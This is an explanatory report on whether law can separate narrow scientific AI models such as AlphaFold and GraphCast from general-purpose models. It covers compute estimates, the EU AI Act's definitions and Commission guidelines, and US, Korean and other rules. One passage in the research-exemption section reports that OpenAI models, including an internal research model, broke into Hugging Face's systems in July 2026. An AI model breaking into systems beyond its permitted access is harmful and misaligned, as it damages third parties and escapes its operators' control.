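# Can governance separate narrow scientific AI from general-purpose AI?

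## What is being separated, and by what tests

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers very different kinds of software. One AI model predicts the shapes of proteins and can do nothing else. Another, the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a contract or debug a program, though nobody built it specifically for either task. Laws and proposed bans on the most capable AI usually target models of the chatbot kind and are meant to leave scientific tools alone. Lawmakers therefore need a way to distinguish the two kinds and a test to determine which kind a given model is.

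A *domain model* is an AI model built for one field, such as protein structure, weather or driving. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and the European Union's AI Act defines a legal category in roughly those words. *Generality*, the width of that range, comes in degrees, which causes much of the difficulty in separating the two kinds of model.

### What goes in and what comes out

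A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence and gives scores for how far to trust the prediction. To make the prediction, it searches databases for similar sequences and for known structures that might serve as templates, as *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* (2022) describes. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AlphaFold 2 far outperformed all earlier systems in 2020 at CASP, a blind test held every two years in which entrants predict unpublished structures. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

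GraphCast, a weather model, takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. Each snapshot holds temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities at 13 pressure levels, plus conditions at the surface. For a longer forecast, the user repeatedly feeds the output back in as the newest snapshot. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a small version with 36.7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *GenCast* (2023) presents a related model that generates many possible forecasts instead of one. Each 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip.

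A driving system takes in camera images, often with radar and laser measurements of distance, and produces a path for the car or commands to steer, brake and accelerate. It does this many times a second, and its output controls a heavy vehicle moving near people.

A large language model takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, in a loop much like GraphCast's. Unlike GraphCast, the model can take questions about law, chemistry or programming, because all of them can be written as text. Developers can also turn such a model into an *agent*, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, often by running other software.

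Even these examples are hard to classify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, along with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, because users can adapt such models to many tasks. A model trained to predict protein structure can also help to predict how proteins interact, find the sites where small molecules bind, or design short ring-shaped proteins. But all of those tasks belong to molecular biology. AlphaFold 3 has *breadth within a domain*, and whoever writes the definition must choose whether that counts as generality. Under Bengio and colleagues' classification, an exemption for narrow AI would not cover AlphaFold 3, one of the best-known scientific models.

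### How developers train them

Most of a model's ability comes from *pre-training*, the first and usually the most expensive stage. Developers run a great deal of data through the model and adjust its parameters after each error to reduce it. To measure the errors, they need correct answers. In supervised learning, the answers are labels, such as a record of which past borrowers repaid their loans. In *self-supervision*, the answers come from the data itself, because developers hide part of a text and train the model to predict what is missing.

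In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call self-supervision perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose models. To fill in blanks in arbitrary sentences, a model has to form some internal representation of language, which is then useful for tasks the model wasn't trained on. They write that task-specific systems almost always come from supervised learning.

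The contrast in training method fits credit scoring and hiring tools better than it fits scientific models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, separates specialised predictors such as AlphaFold from protein language models, which learn from biological sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text. A weather model also learns without human labels, by predicting the next six hours in an archive of past weather. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks. A law on general-purpose AI that relied on the training method alone would therefore cover many scientific models.

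*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. For example, a developer might train a general-purpose model further on X-ray images. Domain models can also be pre-trained and then fine-tuned. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) reports that the operational version of GraphCast was pre-trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017, then fine-tuned on more recent data from a working forecasting system. It is harder to say how fine-tuning affects a model's legal status. Wang and colleagues consider a general-purpose model fine-tuned to make one kind of prediction to be general-purpose still, because it relies on the same broad underlying representation. Two X-ray models with the same output could then be classified differently because only one was built from a general-purpose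 model.

### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If developers go through the same data several times, the total grows in proportion.

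Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters that sees 2 trillion tokens once:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This puts it just over 10²³ FLOP. Above that level, the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* normally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. Its training compute is still only about one-eightieth of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes additional duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

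Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI puts that fraction at 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. A thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of it, would complete the invented model's training in about three and a half days.

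The rule of thumb fits language models but works poorly for other kinds of model. *MegaFold* (2025) explains, for example, that AlphaFold 3 has a step whose compute grows with the cube of the input length. Doubling the length makes that step take about eight times the work but leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Estimating compute for such a model requires counting operations layer by layer or working from the hardware used.

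### Wording, compute or capability

A rule can sort models by describing which ones it covers, or by including a *carve-out*, a written exemption for a named class such as models built for medical research. It can set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a duty or a presumption applies. It can also have someone measure what a model can do.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, similarly sorts legal criteria by how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Schuett argues that each criterion alone would miss risky systems and recommends combining them, for example in a rule for facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and are used in law enforcement.

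A definition worded around a model's purpose stays closest to what a lawmaker has in mind and is easy to apply. Its weakness is that the developer often decides what that purpose is. This hardly matters for GraphCast, a weather model that could not draft a contract whatever its owner intended. It matters more for a language model released "for chemistry", because fine-tuning or even a different prompt can make the same model do very different work.

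A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it measures the effort put into training, and the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In its guidelines, the Commission therefore also considers the kind of output a model generates. A model trained specifically for weather with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's level for general-purpose models, is outside the category if it generates neither language nor images or video from text and can do only a narrow set of tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* gives compute a smaller role, as an "initial filter", and lists capability evaluations among the alternatives.

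Ideally, regulators would measure what a model can do. This is often easy for a domain model because its results can be checked against a known target, as when a forecast is compared with the actual weather. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such target, and that its scores on standard tests are often only weakly related to its performance in real work. A regulator who wants to exempt a narrow model also needs to know what it *cannot* do, and a test covers only the tasks someone thought to try.

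### What a reliable line needs

Schuett draws on the literature on regulation to describe two ways a definition can go wrong. *Over-inclusion* means covering cases that don't need regulation given the rule's objective, and *under-inclusion* means missing cases that do. A single compute threshold can do both. Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as a harmless use that a threshold might cover because it needs so much computing, and bots that spread misinformation as a harmful use that needs too little to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to exempt climate modelling would also exempt more of the bots.

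Two further demands are close to what Schuett calls practicability and flexibility. One is that someone other than the developer can check the result. Wang and colleagues list easy verification as an advantage of compute thresholds, but this holds only when the checker has the developer's records. Epoch AI had to base its estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, a well-known OpenAI model from 2023, on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. It puts the estimate in a class where the true figure may be about 31 times higher or lower. An uncertainty that large can leave it unclear whether a model is above or below any given threshold.

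The line should also last. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from work after pre-training and from extra computing while the model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach no duty to computing in use. Developers can also use distillation, which passes on some of a larger model's ability by training a small model on its outputs. The Commission's method of counting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so the small one can have a modest compute count and still have much of the larger model's ability.

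Rules also change what people build. Wang and colleagues give the example of the European Union's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique for recombining DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to develop crops with commercially attractive traits that fell outside the rules. A line between narrow and general AI would similarly encourage developers to find ways around it.

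### Narrow is not the same as safe

An AI system's generality is not a reliable measure of its danger. Driving is a single narrow task, but mistakes in it kill people. A *biological AI model*, meaning a domain model trained mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, might help someone design a toxin without being able to handle unrelated subjects such as contract law.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), by contrast, treats two risks, loss of control over AI and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as ones that "do not attach to narrow AI systems" for the purpose of sorting legal provisions. This is plausible for loss of control, since a system like GraphCast has no means of acting on anything. For biological weapons, it depends on how models such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 are classified. Bengio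 and colleagues count both as general-purpose, in which case the statement does not apply to them. If they are narrow, the statement becomes a factual claim about what biological models can contribute to a weapon, and only evidence about those models could settle it.

Many general models, however, are small and unremarkable. The Commission justifies its 10²³ FLOP threshold using eight widely used models of around a billion parameters, most of them language models. The most compute used to train any of them was 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifteenth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Act reserves its heavier duties for the most advanced models, a category close to *frontier models*, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

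### Sparing science, or halting everything else

How exact the line must be depends on its purpose. Most existing law aims only to spare harmless science the duties meant for frontier models. In the European Union, those duties include testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack. If the test wrongly catches a protein predictor, its developers lose time and money, but they can argue that it lacks the generality the law requires. The Commission accepts that this can, exceptionally, be true of a model that meets its criterion. If a dangerous general model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still move it into the upper tier by decision. The authorities can therefore correct either mistake afterwards, at least in part.

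Some campaigners and treaty drafters want to go much further and halt the development of general AI while letting science continue. Under such a halt, mistaking a scientific model for a general one would shut down a research programme. Missing even one general model could defeat the purpose, because the model would then exist and anyone who obtained a copy could run it. Developers would also have far more to gain from passing off a general model as a scientific one than they do when it only reduces their paperwork.

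A halt also requires decisions that a law about duties can leave open. For the X-ray reader that began as a general-purpose model, such a law can assign some duties to the company that trained the original and others to the hospital supplier that adapted it, without classifying the finished tool. Under a halt, someone has to decide before training starts, when there is no finished model to test, whether the original may be built at all.

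## Legal analysis: how statutes define a general-purpose model

The laws now in force attach duties to general-purpose models but do not halt them. Legislators mostly define which models are covered with a written description, sometimes adding a compute figure. Wang and colleagues describe four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI that they think should matter to legislators, but they advise against regulating the general-purpose model itself.

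### Four differences, and advice to regulate uses

Task-specific tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or vet tenants all help someone make a decision about a person. They raise the same concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can address them. A general-purpose model's uses have no common purpose and raise different concerns, such as unsuitable material in children's stories, invented facts and leaked client secrets in legal drafting, and insecure code in programming. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, so rules written for the model tend to be, as Wang and colleagues put it, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

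A credit-scoring tool is also easier to test, because the test has a known target, the inputs stay within known limits, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. None of this is true of a model that people might use for anything. Wang and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that the answer depends on what users and businesses later do with the model.

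General-purpose AI also raises legal questions that credit scoring never did, including output that copies protected works, false statements about real people, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Each belongs to a separate body of law with its own experts. Responsibility is also harder to trace, because the developer of a general model often cannot know what customers will do with it, while the builder of a hiring tool usually does. Courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes organised by phone. Once another company has fine-tuned a model, that company's contribution is hard to separate from the original developer's.

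Wang and colleagues built this comparison around tools for hiring and lending, and scientific models don't fit neatly on either side of it. GraphCast can be tested like a task-specific tool, because anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather that followed. A model of protein sequences is just as testable on any one task. But if its developer publishes it and dozens of laboratories adapt it for purposes the developer never considered, responsibility becomes as diffuse as it is for the model behind a chatbot.

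They recommend that a law normally regulate what people do with AI and what results from it. They would accept technical proxies such as compute thresholds only under three conditions: rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

This advice is persuasive for hiring tools. A legislature that followed it in hiring would have little need to separate narrow from general AI, because a screening tool would carry the same duties whatever model it used. The advice helps less with risks that arise before anyone uses a model, such as theft of its parameters, or with harm that no later penalty could undo. Wang and colleagues include their conditions to allow for irreversible harm. Laws on frontier models mostly concern risks of this sort, so they can fall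 within the exception, and their drafters still need a definition.

### Self-supervision as a mark of generality

Under Wang and colleagues' own definition, a system is general-purpose if its developers trained it by self-supervision and for no specific task beyond the one that self-supervision requires. Such a system usually has billions of parameters, but it need not. They admit in a footnote that BERT, an early language model from Google, is an awkward case because it learned by filling in blanks but does not generate fluent new text.

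The definition is even harder to apply to domain models. GraphCast also learned without human labels, and its developers trained it only to predict the next state of the atmosphere, so on a literal reading it qualifies as general-purpose. One could reply that GraphCast's training task is also the job people want it to do, whereas few people want a language model to fill in blanks.

That reply doesn't work for protein language models such as ESM3, a large model that learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins. Filling in missing amino acids is useful mainly because the model forms an internal representation of proteins as it learns. Biologists can use this representation to predict a protein's function or the effect of a mutation, although nobody trained the model specifically for either task. Wang and colleagues explain the versatility of chatbots in the same way. Unlike a chatbot, though,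 the protein model performs only tasks that concern proteins. Self-supervision is some evidence that the developers had no single task in mind, but it is poor evidence of how much the possible tasks vary, which a law on general-purpose AI needs to establish.

This does little damage to their wider argument, since they don't want statutes to depend on such a definition.

### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

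Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission quotes in full in its guidelines, defines a general-purpose AI model. The definition has several parts, and a model must satisfy all of them. It mentions self-supervision but does not require it.

The definition covers AI models, not AI systems, which add components such as a user interface. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, states that the two should be clearly separated and that the definition should be based on the model's key functional characteristics. A company that builds a product on someone else's model therefore has different duties from those of the model's supplier.

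The definition's clause about training begins with "including where", so self-supervised training on a large amount of data is one example of what the definition can cover. A model trained another way can also qualify, and self-supervision alone does not bring GraphCast into the category.

Recital 98 partly undoes this by treating models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as having significant generality and a wide range of tasks. It does not restrict the subject of the data, so a protein language model with a few billion parameters would fit this wording. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but cannot override its articles, so the developer could still argue that the model does not meet the definition itself. Recital 99 would slightly support that argument, because it describes the typical case as a large generative model, which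 produces content such as text, audio, images or video.

The core requirements of Article 3(63) are that a model show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "capable" means that the test is what the model can do, whatever its developer intended. "Competently" excludes a model that performs many tasks but does most of them badly. But the Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct.

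Whether the definition covers AlphaFold 3 may depend on what "significant generality" means. The model predicts a protein's shape, how it binds to DNA and where a drug molecule binds. A biochemist would count these as three tasks, but a lawyer who compares them with translating a poem may see only one. If "significant generality" merely repeats the requirement of a wide range of tasks, the biochemist's count could be enough for the definition to cover AlphaFold 3. If the phrase adds something, it presumably requires the tasks to reach beyond one field, which would exclude AlphaFold 3. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect, which favours the second view, but the text permits both.

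The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". This phrase seems mainly to concern supply channels, since Recital 97 mentions software libraries, online interfaces, downloads and physical copies. It also makes it hard for a developer to avoid the definition by labelling a broad language model "for chemistry", because the rest of the definition depends on capability.

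The requirement that a model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" excludes very little. A weather model easily meets it, since it can feed a flood-warning service, an airline's route planner and an energy trader's price forecasts. Only the requirement about tasks keeps the model outside the category.

### Exemptions for research

Article 3(63) ends with an exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2 has broader exemptions, which apply to the whole Act. Article 2(6) exempts any AI model or system that its developer built specifically for scientific research and development and supplied for no other use, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before release. Recital 25 gives the reasons for these exemptions, which are that the Act should respect freedom of science and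 should not undermine research.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts only models developed specifically for scientific research and used solely for that purpose, so it doesn't cover every protein predictor. A protein model that hospitals also use to interpret patients' mutations doesn't qualify, because research is no longer its sole purpose. A chatbot's model that a university uses only for research doesn't qualify either, because its developer did not build it specifically for research. Commercial drug development is harder to classify. Recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research and exempts it only until the product is on the market or in service.

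In another respect the exemption is wide, because it does not limit how general a model can be. A company could train a broad and powerful model solely for research, including research on AI, and argue that Article 2(6) covers it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, discusses the incident and warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. The closing lines of Recital 97 support this warning. They excuse purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, and they add that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. How these lines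 fit with the unqualified wording of Article 2(6) remains unclear.

Researchers can also lose the protection by accident. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that a demo of research output on a website can count as an AI system. The European Commission regards uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even if the model is free, though the Act requires the supply to be part of a commercial activity.

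If a scientific model did count as general-purpose, the Act's exemption for open-source developers might not help. The exemption removes some documentation duties, but the Commission interprets it as applying only if the licence does not restrict use, for example to research or non-commercial purposes. A laboratory that restricts its model in this way, perhaps out of caution, would have to produce more documentation than one that releases its model to everyone.

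### The Commission's criterion

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025 to make the definition usable. It considered a precise list of capabilities and tasks infeasible because general-purpose models vary so much, so it chose a proxy that developers could check easily. Under paragraph 17, the indicative criterion is that a model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text.

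The Commission intends the compute figure to match Recital 98. In paragraph 18, it describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Assuming about six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches that level after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion.

The condition on output does the most to keep scientific models outside the definition. A compute threshold alone would have covered any sufficiently large model of weather or physics. The reason given for the condition in paragraph 19 is that models can use language "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives them as wide a range of capabilities.

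The Commission first proposed a stricter rule, according to the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission* (2025). The consultation paper set a threshold of 10²² FLOP, and meeting the conditions created a presumption that the developer would have to rebut. The final text raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP and replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion". In a footnote, the Commission explains that several of its reference models below 10²³ FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it judged these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

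Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The exceptions also make a model that misses the criterion general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks. The Commission works through a series of examples, and all but one of the narrow models in them use 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Two of the examples follow.

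| | Weather model | Speech transcriber |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above 10²³ FLOP? | Yes | Yes |
| Generates language, or images or video from text? | No | Yes, text |
| Starting assumption under paragraph 17 | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
| Tasks it can do competently | Narrow set | Narrow set |
| Result | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

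The Commission excludes the transcriber from the category on the condition that it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The weather model's exclusion looks safer because the starting assumption and the model's range of tasks both support it. But the weather model would also fall within the category if it turned out to have significant generality and a wide range of tasks.

Whether or not a model meets the criterion, its classification depends on whether it is general in the Act's sense. The criterion sets the starting assumption and in practice probably affects who has to produce evidence, but it never settles a disputed case. To settle one, the Commission has to return to "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks", the undefined phrases that made guidelines necessary.

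The transcriber's developer might add functions one at a time, training the model to translate speech, then to summarise conversations, then to answer questions about them. By the end it may well be a general-purpose model, but the guidelines contain no method for determining when it became one. In a footnote, the Commission leaves open using benchmarks (standard tests) for this purpose in future.

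The Commission's other examples suggest that it expects a fair amount of breadth. It would also exclude models that can only play chess or video games, make music from text prompts and lyrics, or turn text into speech. But each of these models does one obvious task, and none resembles a protein model that does many different things within one field. The Commission also applies its own wording loosely. Paragraph 17 requires generation from text, but the Commission treats a model that increases the resolution of images as meeting the criterion because it generates images.

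The arrangement still works well for ordinary cases. The developer of a weather model or a large chatbot can easily tell whether its model is general-purpose. The arrangement also keeps domain models out of the Act's upper tier. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk only for general-purpose models, so the presumption would not apply to a weather model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. To rebut the presumption, the developer of a general-purpose model above the threshold must produce evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission will not accept safety measures as that reason.

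### Who answers for a modified model

A laboratory that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for chemistry becomes the provider of a new model, with all the duties that follow, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator: the fine-tuning must take more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

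The invented language model described earlier has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that compute is 4 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train the model on roughly another 670 billion tokens. A laboratory that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of chemistry uses only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the original compute, so it takes on none of these duties.

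If the laboratory doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP otherwise. A modifier that exceeds the compute limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original was a systemic-risk model. In that case the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must also assess and reduce the model's risks.

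The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. A company could therefore use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to biology without becoming its provider. That is thirty times the compute at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

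Compute is a doubtful measure of how much a modification matters. Wang and colleagues point to large performance gains from simple changes in how people adapt a model, so a modification that uses little compute may matter more than one that uses a lot. The rule also does not test whether the modified model is still general. A language model fine-tuned for chemistry usually keeps its other abilities, and the original provider still has its duties. The rule applies only to models that are already general-purpose. If someone extends a weather model until it can do much else, the one-third limit is irrelevant, and the result's status again depends on whether it meets Article 3(63).

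### Changes since July 2025, and the start of enforcement

The criterion appears to be unchanged. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted them that November. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it describes the existing threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the European Commission's download page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, so 18 July 2026 is probably a misprint.

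A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown says the amendments set later deadlines for high-risk systems and add machinery to the products, such as motor vehicles, whose AI the EU regulates mainly through sector legislation. The firm reports no change to the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

Calls for change concern the upper tier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes a compute threshold from 2023, evidently the 10²⁵ FLOP one, that tens of models would soon pass. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would ease obligations for some developers of general-purpose models, but it would not affect a protein predictor, whose status depends on the lower tier.

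The texts alone cannot show how regulators will apply them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that each model will always need a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026), and the procedure was still unsettled two months later. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

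Developers won't know how often "exceptionally" will apply, or what evidence of narrowness the Commission will accept, until there are decisions. If the Commission never pursues a borderline scientific model, the ambiguity would cost developers little beyond legal fees. But it might begin enforcement with such a model after a serious incident, and the undefined phrases would then matter a great deal.

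### California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

American states have concentrated on the most capable models. According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The statute's definition of a foundation model is close to the European one: a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

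A weather model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed California's compute threshold, but SB 53 would not apply because the model was not designed for generality of output and so is not a foundation model. An equally large protein model would be a less clear case. Biologists could adapt it to many tasks, but its developer would argue that it was not designed for generality. California gives more weight to the developer's purpose than European law does, since Article 3(63) has no design criterion and depends on what a model can do. SB 53 also has no separate threshold for biological models like the one in a 2023 US executive order.

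Wang and colleagues criticise New York's bill A6453-B, which became the RAISE Act, for defining AI broadly enough to cover any system that makes predictions or recommendations, while clearly aiming its provisions on theft of model parameters at generative systems. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model mainly by compute above 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million, and did not require the model to be general-purpose. The imagined weather model would have been a frontier model under that text if it had cost enough to train. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Any amendments that adopt California's definition of a foundation model would also adopt its protection for domain models.

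Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, likewise places duties on large developers of frontier models. As in New York, whether it covers a domain model depends on whether a frontier model must first be a foundation model. If so, a weather model is not covered, however much compute it uses. If the compute threshold is the only test, a large enough weather model is covered, and its developer could avoid the duties only through some other limit, such as a minimum annual revenue.

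Other state proposals have the reverse problem. Wang and colleagues cite New Mexico's HB 60, which defines AI to include systems that generate content but requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A credit-scoring company can list such factors, but the developer of a language model trained on much of the internet cannot usefully do so.

South Korea's definitions rely least on generality. Schwab and colleagues examined four definitions in Korean instruments, the most forceful being those in the Framework Act of 2025 and its Enforcement Decree of 2026. Together, they refer to large scale, training on vast amounts of unlabelled data, advanced performance and high potential impact, but none refers to the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Korean law can also cover AI based on a quantitative threshold, official designation or the context in which people use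 it.

The developer of the imagined weather model would therefore have a weaker case for exemption in South Korea than in California or the EU. The model would not be exempt just because it is narrow, so the developer would have to argue about its scale, how advanced it is and how much harm it could do. A driving system trained with a small fraction of the compute might be covered because of how it is used. This approach is less favourable to scientific models than the European one, but there is some logic to it, because a system's breadth does not determine whether it is dangerous.

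### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

South Korea and the European Union are unusual. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. The sample contains 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and proposals that deal with risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting. Fifty-nine of them (58 per cent) do not define general-purpose AI or any equivalent.

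The researchers found 52 definitions in 17 jurisdictions and checked each for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Training on unlabelled data was the most common feature, appearing in 22 definitions. Just over two-thirds of the definitions did not mention a variety of tasks, the feature that corresponds to generality. Eighteen had none of the six features because they defined generative AI by what it produces.

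Only the EU's definitions, taken together, covered all six features. This comparison somewhat favors the EU because, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, they built their list partly from the AI Act. The finding that few definitions mention a variety of tasks is less open to this objection, because it does not depend on how well the whole list suits European law.

Of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, 15 cover a model only if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. A rule about content would usually exclude a weather model, but it would cover a music generator that the European Commission considers too narrow to be general-purpose. A description based on training with unlabelled data fits many protein models, so it can bring scientific models into scope.

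Definitions are also less common in binding instruments, where they would matter most. Schwab and colleagues found twenty binding instruments in the sample, and only five define general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents. The other fifteen mostly regulate people and companies that the authorities already supervised for other reasons, such as online platforms and financial firms. Because these fifteen don't define general-purpose AI, the developer of a scientific model must check whom each one regulates, and for what use, to know whether it applies.

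## Measurements of training compute in scientific models

Most laws on frontier models combine a written description with a compute threshold and rely on the description to exclude scientific models. Drafting would be simpler if the threshold alone could exclude them. That would work only if domain-specific models reliably used less training compute than general-purpose ones, which researchers can measure.

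### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The order (Federal Register, 2023) left the Secretary of Commerce to define which models this covered. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any model trained with more than 10²³ operations on "primarily biological sequence data".

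The order therefore held some scientific models to a stricter standard instead of exempting them. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* points out that biological models got more oversight than general-purpose ones, since a company training a protein model had to report at a thousandth of the compute that applied to everyone else. Weather models had neither an exemption nor a lower threshold, so "any model," read literally, would have included a weather model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

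The passage that sets the two figures does not explain the lower one, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gives the likely reason. Specialised models might help someone to make biological or chemical weapons, and they need far less compute than the models behind chatbots. The largest biological model that Epoch AI knew of at the time had used less than a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered none of the biological models it knew of.

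A model's training data determined whether it counted as biological, and compute only separated the large biological models from the small ones. The classification therefore depended heavily on how "primarily" was interpreted. The LawAI article warns that it may be technically difficult to verify how much of a model's training data is biological, and that it is hard to say how much should be enough.

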